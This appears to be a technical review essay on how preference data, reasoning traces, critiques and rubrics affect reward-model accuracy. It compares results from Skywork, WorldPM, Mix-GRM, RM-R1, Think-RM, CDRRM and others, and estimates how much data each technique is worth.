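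Random labelling errors probably cannot account for gains this large. On objective pairs, language models alone agreed with the gold labels 75% of the time, and with human guidance and retrieved examples they agreed 93% of the time. If the errors were random, each label would carry about 0.19 bits without this help and 0.63 bits with it. The help would then be equivalent to having about 3.4 times as many pairs, or fewer than two doublings. At the rate scores rose with more machine-filtered data, that would add less than 2 points, but the measured difference after round 8 was 4.8. A likely explanation is that unaided language models repeat the same mistakes, such as rewarding a confident answer that is wrong.

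Part of the gain may have come from curation making the training data more similar to the tests, as well as more accurate. The annotators prioritised objective, uncontroversial pairs and discarded those they could not decide, and Liu and colleagues note that the test pairs in several benchmarks also have a clear winner. This similarity does not explain the whole gain, though, because on the team's own held-back human judgements the 8-billion-parameter model agreed with people 81.2% of the time, compared with 74.3% for OpenAI's GPT-4o.

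In its most striking result, the team reports that about 290,000 curated pairs, or 1.8% of the 16-million-pair mixture, were enough for an 8-billion-parameter model to beat the previous best open reward model, which has 70 billion parameters. This is encouraging, but it is one point on one training curve of a preliminary model, so it gives little indication of how much results vary between runs. The pipeline that produced those 290,000 pairs also used filters that had learned from all the human-verified data.

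More importantly, Liu and colleagues list the 70-billion-parameter rival among the models built on Skywork's earlier datasets, and the earlier dataset they used as their seed has only 80,000 pairs. The rival is therefore not an example of training on millions of pairs, and the smaller model may well have been trained on more preference pairs than the rival it beat. The comparison shows that good data can make up for a smaller backbone, but not that a few good pairs can replace many ordinary ones.

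### Objective and subjective preferences

Adding pairs from Skywork's uncurated pool stopped helping before the total reached 16 million, but another uncurated dataset of about that size kept helping. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) built 15 million preference pairs from votes on StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. For each question, they took two replies with different net votes and labelled the higher-voted one as better. They trained scalar reward models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters in one pass through the data and tracked the Bradley–Terry loss on test pairs from other sources. How far the loss fell depended on the kind of test.

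On adversarial tests, where the worse answer is well written but contains an error or does not address the question, the loss fell steadily with more data for all three model sizes. On tests with objectively correct answers, the effect of more data depended on model size. The 1.5-billion-parameter model did not improve on any of them. The 7-billion-parameter model improved slightly on simple programming and on following instructions but got worse on harder coding and science questions. The 72-billion-parameter model improved on every objective test.

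On subjective tests, more data did not help at any size, and the loss levelled off early or rose. These tests used votes from Chatbot Arena (also called LMSYS Arena), trained annotators' ratings from the HelpSteer2 dataset, and helpfulness judgements by GPT-4.

Wang and colleagues suspect that their models conflicted with crowd voters and GPT-4 over style. Early in training, the models relied heavily on length, ranking 82% of pairs correctly when the longer reply was better but only 57% when the shorter reply was better. Accuracy on the shorter-is-better pairs then rose with the logarithm of the amount of data, while accuracy on the other pairs hardly changed. So the models slowly stopped treating length as a sign of quality, while crowd voters and GPT-4 may have kept rewarding it.

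This explains some of the pattern. After the researchers adjusted for length and formatting, the 72-billion-parameter model beat the 7-billion-parameter one on the crowd and annotator tests, but not on GPT-4's judgements. The adjusted scores still did not improve with more data, which the researchers call an open question. The adjustment made little difference to HelpSteer2, whose trained annotators were less swayed by style and which showed no benefit from more data either.

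A second experiment shows that the useful amount of preference data can depend heavily on the judge. Reward models from different points in training each picked the best of 256 answers to a prompt, and a language model judge compared the chosen answers with those of a reference system. On Alpaca Eval, whose judge picks the best output from a human perspective, the 72-billion-parameter reward model did best after 0.6 million pairs. On Arena Hard, whose judge is instructed to favor concise answers, the same model kept improving until 10 million pairs, more than 16 times as many.

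More data can help reward models learn subjective preferences. Liu and colleagues tested their models on the human votes in PPE, which also come from Chatbot Arena. An earlier Skywork model scored 62.2, while one of the same size trained on 26 million curated pairs scored 77.3. Their tests of single datasets suggest that part of the reason is where the data comes from. A reward model trained only on 100,000 Arena votes scored 69.4 on this benchmark, higher than with any other single dataset or all the datasets combined (65.5), although it averaged only 61.7 across all seven benchmarks. StackExchange voters and chatbot users probably want different things, and if so, 15 million StackExchange votes cannot replace 100,000 Arena votes for predicting what chatbot users prefer.

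The forum votes were more useful as preparation. Wang and colleagues trained 72-billion-parameter reward models on three ordinary preference datasets, with and without a first round of training on the 15 million votes. Some of the accuracies, adjusted for style, were:

| Test | 7,000 pairs | 7,000 pairs after forum training | 100,000 pairs | 800,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human votes (PPE) | 64.8 | 66.7 | 65.1 | 68.1 |
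| Helpfulness (RMB) | 77.8 | 78.5 | 79.8 | 79.3 |
| Mathematics (PPE) | 69.9 | 77.2 | 72.8 | 79.4 |
| Programming (PPE) | 70.5 | 78.8 | 75.0 | 82.3 |
| Harmlessness (RMB) | 69.4 | 70.3 | 69.6 | 60.5 |

A model trained on 7,000 pairs after the forum training did better than one trained on 100,000 pairs without it on four of these five tests, and by more than 3 points in mathematics and programming. The three datasets come from different sources, so these counts don't give a clean ratio for how many pairs the forum training replaces. They are still good evidence that earlier training can replace a large number of carefully collected labels. A small sample count can also be misleading, because a report of this model's final training stage would list 7,000 pairs and leave out the 15 million used earlier.

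### What "brute-force scaling" means

When people contrast reasoning with brute-force scaling, they usually mean training a scalar model on an enormous number of pairs. This approach had different results on two datasets. StackExchange votes helped on most tests without any filtering, while Skywork's raw pool soon stopped helping. The source of the labels probably accounts for much of the difference. StackExchange has moderators and a fairly consistent community of voters, whereas Skywork's pool combined dozens of datasets, mostly of machine-written text, whose labels followed different standards.

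Tests with datasets of equal size support this. Wang and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models on 800,000 pairs from each of three forums. The models scored 84.4 on RewardBench with StackExchange pairs, 77.0 with Reddit pairs and 69.0 with Quora pairs. They then used an existing 72-billion-parameter reward model to filter the data, removing every pair on which it disagreed with the votes. The Quora score rose to 85.4 with fewer pairs, while the StackExchange score rose only to 84.9.

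They also trained models on the StackExchange pairs that the filter had rejected. If those labels had been random, the models would have scored around 50% on RewardBench. A model trained on the pairs where the filter disagreed most strongly with the voters scored 15.8%. Reversing its choices would give 84.2%, about as good as a model trained on the kept pairs, so the rejected labels were as consistent as the accepted ones but expressed the opposite preferences.

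Wang and colleagues conclude that such filtering mainly teaches the new model to copy the old one, and they argue for keeping labels that contradict the old model as genuine human preferences. They have a point about the filter's effect, since every pair that survives has the label the filtering model would have chosen. Human votes still affect which pairs remain, but they no longer overrule the filter on any of them. This is an improvement only if the filter is closer than the voters to what the developer wants.

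The same reasoning applies to Skywork's second stage, where every retained label had to match the gold reward model's choice. The 26 million labels therefore mostly extend the knowledge in at most 500,000 human-verified pairs, and what the language models already knew, to a much wider range of prompts, rather than adding 26 million independent human judgements. This can be very useful if the filter is accurate. When people checked samples of the second-stage data, they agreed with 86% of the labels the filter had kept and 92% of those it had reversed. When two of Skywork's older reward models were combined as the filter, the figures were only 71% and 60%.

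Despite their different sample counts, large curated datasets and reasoning reward models thus both depend on a modest number of human judgements and a great deal of knowledge from language models. Curation uses that knowledge once, before training, to decide which labels to trust. Enormous datasets are also not standard practice elsewhere. NVIDIA's Nemotron-Cascade (December 2025) used about 82,000 preference pairs. A claim that reasoning has replaced millions of pairs should specify which pairs, because a model may not need reasoning to beat one trained on millions of unfiltered labels of mixed origin. According to Skywork's figures, a scalar model can do so with a fraction of the data once the labels have been checked.

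## Experiments that keep the preference data fixed and change the reasoning

When two reward models learn from different preference pairs, as Skywork's did, one may be more accurate because it had better labels, more relevant prompts or more data. An experiment can rule out all three explanations by training both models from the same backbone on the same pairs and changing only what they write before the verdict. This measures the improvement at equal data, but converting it into a data-equivalence ratio also requires a learning curve.

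In most of these experiments, a teacher model writes the reasoning traces, so a better score could come from either the form of the reasoning or the teacher's knowledge. Some experiments separate these two causes much better than others.

### How Mix-GRM builds its traces

Zhang and colleagues ran the most detailed experiment of this kind. They trained Mix-GRM, a reward model built on Qwen3-8B-Base, on about 30,000 preference pairs covering chat, science, programming, mathematics, safety and instruction following. They used about 9,000 of the pairs for supervised fine-tuning and 21,000 for reinforcement learning.

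The idea behind it is that different tasks call for different reasoning. An answer to an open-ended request can fail in many ways, so a judge should check many criteria (breadth). The answer to a mathematics problem is mostly right or wrong, so a judge should solve the problem (depth). The researchers built both kinds of trace from the same raw material:

1. The teacher, DeepSeek-V3, writes an ordinary free-form evaluation of a pair.
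2. The same model then splits this evaluation into units, usually three to five. Each unit contains a principle (a criterion such as factual precision), a judgement of the two answers on that principle, and a sub-verdict naming the better one.
3. For a breadth trace, the teacher writes two independent evaluations and merges their units, combining duplicates. The merging step may not add anything new.
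4. For a depth trace, the teacher first solves the task. It then picks at most three principles, discards the earlier judgements and writes new ones that rely on the solution, which becomes part of the trace.

In one example, a user asks in Japanese whether Afghanistan is a puppet of Pakistan. One answer is detailed but in English, and the other is in Japanese. The breadth trace included a principle about matching the user's language and led to a verdict for the Japanese answer. The depth trace focused on the history and led to a verdict for the English answer, as did the ordinary evaluation.

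The main model learns from breadth traces on subjective pairs and from depth traces on pairs with an objectively correct answer. The baseline learns from ordinary free-form evaluations. Both then go through reinforcement learning on the same pairs for 100 steps with a batch size of 128. If the batch size counts pairs, each model trained on only about 12,800 of the 21,000 pairs in this stage. That affects any count of "samples", though not the comparison between the models.

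### What the structured traces added

After fine-tuning, the model with mixed traces averaged 75.1 on five benchmarks and the baseline 73.3. After reinforcement learning, the averages were 79.4 and 76.9, so the lead grew from 1.8 to 2.5 points. By then the model with mixed traces led on all five benchmarks, with margins ranging from 0.8 points on PPE to 3.9 on RM-Bench.

Zhang and colleagues report one score per model, with no repeated runs or error bars. On benchmarks of this size, the choice of test prompts alone gives the difference between two average scores a standard error of about half a point. Differences between training runs add further uncertainty, and Skywork's reward models differed by up to 0.6 points when trained on comparable datasets. The overall lead is probably real, but effects of a point or less could easily be due to chance.

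At the rates at which scalar models have improved with more data, a lead of 1.8 points corresponds to a fairly small increase in data. If each doubling adds 2 points, roughly the rate for Skywork's human-guided data, the lead is equivalent to having about 1.9 times as many pairs. At 0.6 points per doubling, the rate for the uncurated pool, it is equivalent to having eight times as many. For the lead after reinforcement learning, the multiples are 2.4 and 18. These estimates are rough because the rates come from other backbones and benchmarks. But for the 1.8-point lead to equal the effect of the 278-fold difference in sample counts between Mix-GRM's first stage and its rival FARE-8B, each doubling would have to add only about 0.2 points.

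The two training stages allow another rough comparison. Reinforcement learning on the further pairs raised the baseline from 73.3 to 76.9, while the mixed traces reached 75.1 without reinforcement learning. Better traces therefore did not replace the second stage or its pairs.

Splitting the tests into subjective preferences and objective correctness, and training models on only one kind of trace, gives a more interesting picture:

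| Traces | Preference, after fine-tuning | Correctness, after fine-tuning | Preference, after reinforcement learning | Correctness, after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 68.2 | 72.2 | 68.9 | 76.4 |
| Breadth only | 69.3 | 70.2 | 71.0 | 71.5 |
| Depth only | 65.9 | 72.8 | 71.0 | 77.7 |
| Mixed | 70.0 | 73.5 | 72.6 | 78.7 |

After fine-tuning, breadth alone raised preference accuracy by 1.1 points but lowered correctness by 2.0, while depth alone lowered preference accuracy by 2.3 points and raised correctness by 0.6. That 0.6-point gain is an average of large changes in both directions. With depth traces, accuracy rose from 71.8 to 83.6 on PPE's mathematics pairs, but fell from 86.4 to 81.1 on RMB's programming pairs and from 81.4 to 75.4 on RewardBench 2's mathematics questions.

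Zhang and colleagues conclude that the value of each kind of reasoning depends strictly on the task, but their results after reinforcement learning fit this less well. The depth-only model caught up with the breadth-only model on preferences and beat the ordinary traces on both kinds of test, while the breadth-only model ended 4.9 points behind ordinary traces on correctness. A simpler reading is that solving the task first helps fairly generally once the model has been trained to do it, and that a long list of criteria can distract from an obvious error. The mixture still did best, beating the depth-only model by 1.6 points on preferences and 1.0 on correctness.

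The researchers also counted how often the models used the "right" style for a test question, identifying the style by signs such as the number of principles and stock phrases. The share rose from 73% after fine-tuning to 95% after reinforcement learning. Since the reward depended only on the verdict, they argue that the model learned on its own which style suits which task.

This is suggestive, but reinforcement learning also tends to make a model's most common behaviour more common. The fine-tuning data had already matched style to task in every example, so a small advantage for the matched style might have been enough to produce this result. Training a model on the reverse assignment, with depth for preferences and breadth for correctness, would test this, but Zhang and colleagues report no such run. If the original assignment works better, reinforcement learning should reverse that model's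 habits.

### Whether the teacher's extra work explains the gain

The mixed-trace model seems to have learned from about twice as much teacher reasoning as its baseline, including worked solutions to the objective tasks. Each breadth or depth trace took two reasoning passes by DeepSeek-V3. The paper's cost comparison covers only the structured styles, but a caption elsewhere describes the ordinary trace as a single evaluation.

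More teacher text alone did not raise the overall score. The breadth-only and depth-only models also had two passes per trace, but they scored 69.8 and 69.4 overall after fine-tuning, slightly below the 70.2 for ordinary traces. The second pass seems to have helped only when the type of trace suited the task.

Another of the paper's experiments suggests that more work by the teacher may have mattered about as much as the structure did. Accuracy rose each time the researchers merged in units from another evaluation, up to four. A model trained with only the ten most frequent principles from four evaluations scored 71.8 on preferences and 72.7 on correctness. If these scores are comparable with the main results after fine-tuning, this model slightly outperformed the mixed one despite using no depth traces. The scores are also hard to reconcile with the finding that breadth harms correctness.

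The structured traces also reached the right result more often, in 90.2% of cases for breadth and 88.5% for depth, compared with 87.1% for the raw evaluations. This probably explains little. When the researchers fine-tuned a model on 9,000 traces with only correct verdicts, it scored 70.1, and without that filter it scored 69.8. (Their stated reason for keeping the wrong verdicts is that filtering made results worse, which these two figures do not support.)

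The 1.8 points combine the effects of structure, of matching the trace to the task, and probably of an extra pass by the teacher. A baseline trained on two ordinary evaluations of each pair would remove most of the uncertainty about how much each contributes.

### Verdicts alone against written reasoning

Chen and colleagues made a bigger change with RM-R1. Instead of comparing two kinds of trace, they compared training with traces to training on verdicts alone, using the same 32-billion-parameter backbone. The verdict-only model is still a language model that names the better answer, but it does so immediately. They ran the comparison on the 9,000 or so pairs that had teacher traces and on the full set of about 72,000:

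| Training | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RMB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9,000 pairs, verdicts only | 88.8 | 74.8 | 66.9 |
| 9,000 pairs, with traces | 89.0 | 76.3 | 72.0 |
| All pairs, verdicts only | 90.9 | 75.4 | 65.9 |
| All pairs, traces then reinforcement learning | 91.4 | 79.1 | 73.0 |

Reasoning improved the average by 3.8 points on the full data. On 9,000 pairs the improvement was about 2.3 points. (The paper's printed averages imply 2.6, but the average for the verdict-only model does not quite match its three scores.)

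Because the table has two data sizes, it comes closer than Mix-GRM's results to measuring a data-equivalence ratio. On average, the model trained with reasoning on 9,000 pairs scored 79.1, while the verdict-only model trained on eight times as many scored 77.4. This is good evidence that reasoning can substitute for data, but the result depends heavily on the benchmark. On RewardBench, the extra data improved the verdict-only model by 2.1 points, while adding reasoning at equal data improved it by only 0.2, so the ratio is about 1.2. On RM-Bench, the extra data added 0.6 points and reasoning added 1.5, which gives a ratio of about 200, but the 0.6-point gain could be chance, and so could the ratio. On RMB, the extra data lowered the score, so the ratio can't be calculated.

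Most of the average improvement comes from RMB, and part of that gain may exist because verdict-only training lowered RMB scores, not because reasoning raised them. In the same paper, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with no reward-model training scored 68.9 on RMB from a prompt alone, higher than either verdict-only model. This is weak evidence because the Llama model is larger and different. RMB scores for RM-R1's own backbone before training would help show whether verdict-only training lowered performance.

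Chen and colleagues also took the model trained on reasoning traces and trained it further on verdicts alone, so that it stopped writing traces. It then scored 77.8, only 0.4 points more than the model that had never been trained on traces. Most of the benefit seems to require the model to reason each time it judges, so training on traces first would add little for a developer who wants immediate verdicts that use little compute.

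Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the teacher, wrote the first drafts of the reasoning traces. About a quarter reached the wrong verdict, mostly on harder chat prompts, and OpenAI's o3 rewrote those after being given the correct answer. For the other three quarters, Claude apparently reached the human label without seeing it. Most of the traces therefore taught Claude's own way of judging, which the model trained only on verdicts had no chance to learn.

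### Scalar models against short and long reasoning

Neither experiment includes a scalar reward model trained on the same pairs. *Think-RM* (Hong, Yu and colleagues, 2025) includes one, and also tests short and long reasoning separately. The researchers started with the 10,000 pairs in HelpSteer2-Preference, for which human annotators had recorded both a choice and a written justification. QwQ, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, wrote ten long traces for each pair, and the researchers kept the 6,000 pairs on which at least one trace reached the human label.

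They then trained several reward models on these pairs, all with the same 8-billion-parameter Llama backbone. The short-reasoning models learned either from the human justifications or from the brief explanations QwQ gave after thinking. The long-reasoning model learned from QwQ's thinking, using the longest trace with a correct verdict for each pair. HelpSteer3 in the table is a newer and harder set of human preferences from similar sources.

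| Model | HelpSteer3 | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained baseline | 65.3 | 71.0 | 63.8 |
| Scalar | 71.9 | 78.1 | 68.3 |
| Short reasoning, human justifications | 72.0 | 80.8 | 67.8 |
| Short reasoning, QwQ explanations | 72.0 | 78.3 | 67.5 |
| Long reasoning, fine-tuning only | 71.5 | 85.4 | 75.2 |
| Long reasoning, with reinforcement learning | 73.3 | 86.4 | 75.1 |

Short reasoning hardly helped. The scalar model tied with both short-reasoning models on HelpSteer3 and was slightly ahead on RM-Bench. The short-reasoning models led on RewardBench, mainly because of safety prompts. In that benchmark's reasoning section, where written analysis should help most, the scalar model scored 80.7 and the short-reasoning models scored 76.3 and 73.2.

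An earlier and widely copied design has the reward model write a critique of an answer before scoring it. *Critique-Out-Loud Reward Models* (Ankner, 2024) reports that such models beat classic reward models on RewardBench by 4.65 points with an 8-billion-parameter backbone and by 5.84 with a 70-billion-parameter one. The output is still a score, so the comparison changes less than a switch to pairwise verdicts would. But the result calls for caution, because RewardBench is also where short reasoning looked best in Hong and colleagues' experiments, and that advantage disappeared on a harder benchmark.

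Long reasoning gave much larger gains, with unusually good evidence that the reasoning itself matters. QwQ wrote both the long traces of its thinking and the explanations that summarized it, for the same pairs. After fine-tuning alone, the student trained on the traces scored 7.7 points higher on RM-Bench than the one trained on the explanations. Choosing the longest correct trace instead of the shortest also raised accuracy on every benchmark, with the pairs, the teacher and the number of attempts unchanged.

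The amount of text alone does not explain the difference either. The model trained on human justifications scored 68.1 on RM-Bench with a majority vote over 16 short evaluations, which used about 1,500 tokens per judgement. The finished long-reasoning model scored 75.1 using about 1,800.

The gains were very uneven across subjects. On RM-Bench, the long-reasoning model's accuracy was 72.3 on mathematics, compared with 59.5 for the scalar model, but only 54.7 on programming, compared with 53.9. On HelpSteer3, the reasoning model's overall lead of 1.4 points came entirely from programming prompts. The two models tied at 70.7 on general prompts, and the scalar model led by 0.3 points on multilingual prompts and 1.7 on science and engineering. For everyday human preferences, the scalar model did about as well from the same 6,000 pairs while using a fraction of the compute per judgement.

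The filter also put the scalar model at a disadvantage. Annotators had labelled 10,000 pairs, and the scalar model could have trained on all of them because it needs no traces, but the comparison gave it 40% fewer. However, the filter probably removed some mistaken labels, which would have helped every model.

Those 4,000 pairs could have mattered. In another version of the experiment, the models had to predict the strength of each preference, and the stricter filter left only 4,000 pairs. The scalar model then scored about 3 points lower on HelpSteer3 and 2 points lower on RM-Bench than the one trained on 6,000 pairs. The short-reasoning models lost about half a point on HelpSteer3 and gained about one on RM-Bench. The two training sets differ in content as well as size, so Hong and colleagues avoid direct comparisons between them. Still, this pattern would be expected if very small datasets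 hurt scalar models more than short-reasoning models, and if scalar models were still improving quickly at 6,000 pairs.

### Changing the reasoning without a teacher

The best way to exclude the teacher's knowledge is to let the model write all its own traces. Chen and colleagues tested this on RewardBench with the same 32-billion-parameter backbone, which scored 85.8 before training. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 89.5 with a plain prompt, to 90.1 with a prompt that asked the model to write a rubric before judging, and to 90.8 with one that asked it to sort prompts into chat and reasoning tasks and solve the reasoning tasks itself. Fine-tuning on teacher traces before the reinforcement learning brought the score to 91.4.

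Better instructions about how to reason added 1.3 points without any teacher text, compared with 3.7 for the reinforcement learning itself. RewardBench has 2,985 test pairs, which gives each score a standard error of about half a point, so none of the smaller differences is certain on its own. The model that learned from verdicts alone on the full data scored 90.9 on this benchmark, so written reasoning had no advantage there without the teacher's traces.

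In *Think Twice*, Jiao, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found larger effects from changing the order of reasoning. They used reinforcement learning to train models with 8 and 14 billion parameters on the models' own two-turn traces. In the first turn, the model chooses a few criteria from a fixed list of nine (about 2.5 on average in one test) and notes possible faults in each answer. In the second, it rereads the answers with those faults in mind and gives its verdict. The researchers think ordinary judges spread their attention over too many criteria and examine none of them closely.

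Removing the second turn cost the larger model 3.7 points on RMB. Replacing the first turn with one that had no particular focus still lowered accuracy by up to 2.8 points, so what the model does in that turn seems to matter, not just how much text it produces. Combining both turns into one instruction also lowered the scores. So did adding a third or fourth turn, perhaps because the model began to find faults that weren't there. The 8-billion-parameter two-turn model took 9.5 seconds per judgement, compared with 0.015 seconds for a scalar model of similar size.

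Jiao and colleagues also had to force their models to reason. When they stopped penalising traces that broke the required format, the models learned to skip the analysis and give only an answer, and their accuracy fell. Chen and colleagues found that a reward for correct formatting made no clear difference, but their models had already learned the format from teacher traces. Models may therefore need something besides preference labels to make them reason, such as a strictly enforced format or examples from a teacher.

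## Experiments that add critiques or rubrics to the data

Developers can add a critique of each answer's strengths and faults to a preference pair, or a rubric, which lists criteria that a good answer should meet. A language model usually writes this text. The rater's choice stays the same, so any improvement comes from the added text.

Unlike the reasoning traces in the previous experiments, a critique or rubric can come from one model and go to another, so it matters when the reward model receives it. If the reward model receives critiques only during training, they can only help it learn from its labels. If a critic also comments on every answer the finished reward model scores, the critic does part of the judging, and a count of training samples does not include that work.

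### Critiques for a scalar reward model

Ye, Greenlee-Scott and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques*, added critiques to the input of a scalar reward model. They gave a language model a prompt and one answer, without the preference label or the other answer, and asked for a short paragraph on the answer's helpfulness and correctness. They then appended each critique to its answer and trained the reward model on the combined text with the usual pairwise loss, plus a margin that required a larger score gap when the annotator's preference was stronger. The same language model also wrote critiques of the answers used at test time.

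The training set had 5,000 human-labelled pairs. The researchers compared six critics and also trained models on up to 200,000 plain pairs. For a 35-billion-parameter base model, the RewardBench scores, weighted by the number of prompts in each section, were:

| Critic | Score with 5,000 pairs | Plain pairs needed for the same score | Plain pairs per critiqued pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9 | 5,000 | 1 |
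| Command R (35B) | 66.9 | about 62,000 | 12 |
| LLaMA2-70B-Chat | 66.9 | about 62,000 | 12 |
| Command R+ (103B) | 69.0 | about 90,000 | 18 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 74.7 | more than 200,000 | more than 40 |

The paper's best-known claim, that one good critique is worth about 40 plain pairs, comes from dividing 200,000 by 5,000 in the last row. The plain model never caught up, so 40 is a minimum for this experiment. "One critique" is loose wording, though, because each training pair came with two critiques and the critic had to write two more for every test pair.

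The ratio depends heavily on the critic. Critiques by a small model, LLaMA2-7B-Chat, lowered the score of a 7-billion-parameter base model from 53.2 to 44.6, while GPT-4 Turbo's raised it to 65.1. In an early test, a small number of human-written critiques did slightly better than GPT-4 Turbo's.

The benefit of critiques also depends on how much preference data the model is trained on. When Ye and colleagues added Command R+ critiques to larger training sets, the advantage was greatest between 5,000 and 50,000 pairs and had almost disappeared by 200,000. For this critic, the data-equivalence ratio therefore fell from about 18 to about 1. This is one of the few experiments that tested enough training-set sizes to show such a decline.

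Critiques did not help when the starting model was Command R, which had already learned from a large amount of preference data. It scored 77.8 after training on 5,000 pairs without critiques and 77.2 with GPT-4 Turbo's critiques. On PandaLM, another set of human-labelled pairs, its accuracy fell from 63.4 to between 51 and 55, whichever critic the researchers used.

The average score also hides a failure on ordinary chat prompts, where the 35-billion-parameter base model with GPT-4 Turbo's critiques chose the better answer only 38% of the time, worse than guessing. Increasing the training set to 10,000 pairs brought accuracy on those prompts to about 91%. For chat, a few thousand more labels apparently improved accuracy far more than the best critiques did.

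A reward model trained with critiques might only reproduce the judgments of the model that wrote them. To test this, Ye and colleagues had Command R+, which wrote the critiques, grade the answers from 0 to 10. Command R+ ranked 7% of the reasoning pairs correctly, or 37% if it wrote a critique first. The base model trained with Command R+'s critiques ranked 81% correctly. Ye and colleagues conclude that critiques do more than transfer knowledge.

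The test doesn't fully support that conclusion, because many of the judge's errors were ties, which counted as wrong. If a critique identifies a bug but the critic gives both programs 8 out of 10, the reward model still receives the information about the bug. Making the critic choose between the two answers would have been a fairer test. The test also covered only Command R+, and the estimate of 40 depends on GPT-4 Turbo.

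### Rubrics from contrasting the two answers

Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *CDRRM*, use rubrics instead of critiques. Their reward model has two parts, both built on Qwen3-8B: a generator that reads the prompt and both answers and writes a rubric, and a judge that applies the rubric. They made the training rubrics in three steps:

1. In contrastive profiling, a teacher model with 235 billion parameters examines each answer separately. It selects the relevant dimensions from a list of eight, such as factual accuracy and safety. For each finding, it must quote the passage in the answer and the requirement in the prompt that it concerns.
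2. In rubric synthesis, the teacher compares the two profiles and writes a small set of rules that separate the answers.
3. In filtering, a language model judges the pair using the rubric. The researchers keep the rubric only if the verdict matches the preference label.

They trained the generator on 3,000 of these examples and the judge on another 3,000 pairs, for which the teacher wrote both the justifications and the verdicts.

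In one test case, a user asked for an executive summary of a company's website. One answer was a complete paragraph, and the other was a long, heavily formatted report that broke off mid-sentence. Without a rubric, the judge preferred the report for its detail. After the generator wrote a rule that the summary must not be cut off, the judge chose the paragraph.

With the rubrics, the frozen judge (Qwen3-8B without further training) averaged 85.8 on RewardBench, RM-Bench and RMB. Training the judge as well raised this to 87.0. Giving the rubric generator more training examples improved the frozen judge's score only slightly, from 85.6 with 1,000 examples to 86.0 with 12,000, or about 0.1 points per doubling. The trained judge improved up to 3,000 examples and then stayed about level up to 20,000.

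Liu and colleagues take this as evidence of data efficiency, and it does show that the generator needs few examples. But the curve starts at 1,000 examples, and without a score for rubrics written by an untrained generator, it is hard to tell how much those first 1,000 taught it. They may mostly have taught it to follow a format and look for decisive faults. The flat curve also means that this system would gain almost nothing from more preference data.

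How the teacher produced the rubrics mattered much more than how many there were. In a version without contrastive profiling, the teacher wrote rubrics directly, and the researchers trained a generator on them with the same backbone and settings. The average was 79.0, which was 6.8 points lower than with profiling. If each doubling of the number of examples adds 0.1 points, no realistic number of extra examples would close that gap. Both versions used the same dataset, which makes the comparison informative, but profiling also gave the teacher more opportunities to work on each pair.

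The word "rubric" is slightly misleading here because the generator has access to both responses. One test question asks for the radius of four equal circles that surround a circle of radius 1. The generator's rubric required the correct final value, 1 + √2, so a judge using it only has to check which response contains that value. The generator does much of the reasoning, so the score of 85.8 can't be credited to the frozen judge alone.

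### What the same judge scores without rubrics

The value of these rubrics depends on how well the frozen judge does without them. Liu and colleagues report an average of 76.4 for a judge that compares the answers directly, which would mean the rubrics add 9.4 points. But they say the versions in this comparison were trained identically, so it is unclear whether the direct judge had any training.

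A much higher baseline appears in work by Xie, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics*. They also used Qwen3-8B as an untrained judge, but turned on its "thinking" mode, in which the model reasons at length before it answers. The prompt template for CDRRM's judge turns this mode off. R3, a 2025 reward model by Anugraha and colleagues designed to apply whatever rubric it receives, has a version with the same backbone, which allows a rough comparison on two benchmarks:

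| System built on Qwen3-8B | Training examples | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct judge in the CDRRM experiments | unclear | 79.7 | 74.7 |
| CDRRM, frozen judge | 3,000 | 90.4 | 86.1 |
| CDRRM, trained judge | 6,000 | 92.0 | 85.8 |
| R3 | 14,000 | 87.5 | 82.1 |
| Thinking on, no rubric | 0 | 92.9 | 86.9 |
| Thinking on, rubric from 70 pairs | 70 | 93.5 | 88.3 |

With thinking on and no rubric, the untrained model scored slightly higher than either version of CDRRM. Its RewardBench score comes from a majority of five votes, which raises it a little, but its RM-Bench score comes from a single attempt. Differences of about a point could be due to the scoring setup. But the two baselines without rubrics differ by more than 12 points on each benchmark, most likely because of thinking.

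CDRRM's rubrics therefore seem to replace the judge's own thinking more than they replace preference labels. This could still be useful if a rubric and a short judgement took fewer tokens than a long reasoning trace. But the results are weak evidence that 3,000 examples can replace a large preference dataset, since the same backbone does about as well on these two benchmarks without those examples.

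The R3 results have the same problem. Xie and colleagues list an 8-billion-parameter version trained on 14,000 examples and a 14-billion-parameter version trained on 4,000. The larger model scored 89.3 on RewardBench and 84.9 on RM-Bench, beating the smaller one with less than a third of the data. But it had a stronger backbone and a different training method (LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights), so the two results do not form a learning curve. Without R3's fine-tuning, Qwen3-14B with thinking on scored 92.7 and 87.7, beating the larger R3 model on both benchmarks. Fine-tuning may make a model better at following unfamiliar rubrics, which these averages would not show, but the scores are not evidence that it reduced the need for preference data.

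### General criteria from 70 pairs

The 70-pair rubric in the table comes from a method also known as Auto-Rubric. Unlike CDRRM, it produces one list of criteria for all prompts and does not update any model's weights.

The method takes ten preference pairs at a time. For each pair, Qwen3-32B writes criteria that explain why the preferred answer is better, then uses them to judge the pair. If it picks the wrong answer, it revises the criteria, up to ten times. On HelpSteer3's human preferences, this raised the share of pairs it judged correctly from 86.1% to 95.8%. The method then selects a varied subset of all the criteria written so far and moves on to the next ten pairs. It stopped after 70 pairs, about 1.5% of the dataset, with about 60 criteria, which the researchers arranged under five headings: factual accuracy, compliance with requirements, clarity, coverage, and fidelity to the context.

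Xie and colleagues emphasise that Qwen3-8B with this rubric scored 80.9 on RewardBench 2, while a Skywork scalar model with the same backbone scored 78.2 after training on 26 million pairs. They describe this as a 370,000-fold reduction in data. The ratio is much less impressive given that the untrained judge nearly matched the Skywork model without a rubric or any preference pairs. It averaged 81.8 across four benchmarks (RewardBench, RewardBench 2, RM-Bench and JudgeBench), against 82.0 for the Skywork model.

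The rubric itself accounts for the rise from 81.8 to 84.6, or 2.8 points. Most of this came from RewardBench 2, where the gain was 6.5 points, compared with 0.6 on RewardBench. On RewardBench 2, the 32-billion-parameter judge gained 25.5 points on ambiguous cases, 10.3 on safety and 8.8 on factual accuracy, but less than one point on mathematics. A general reminder to check facts and follow instructions seems to help much less when the judge has to solve the problem itself.

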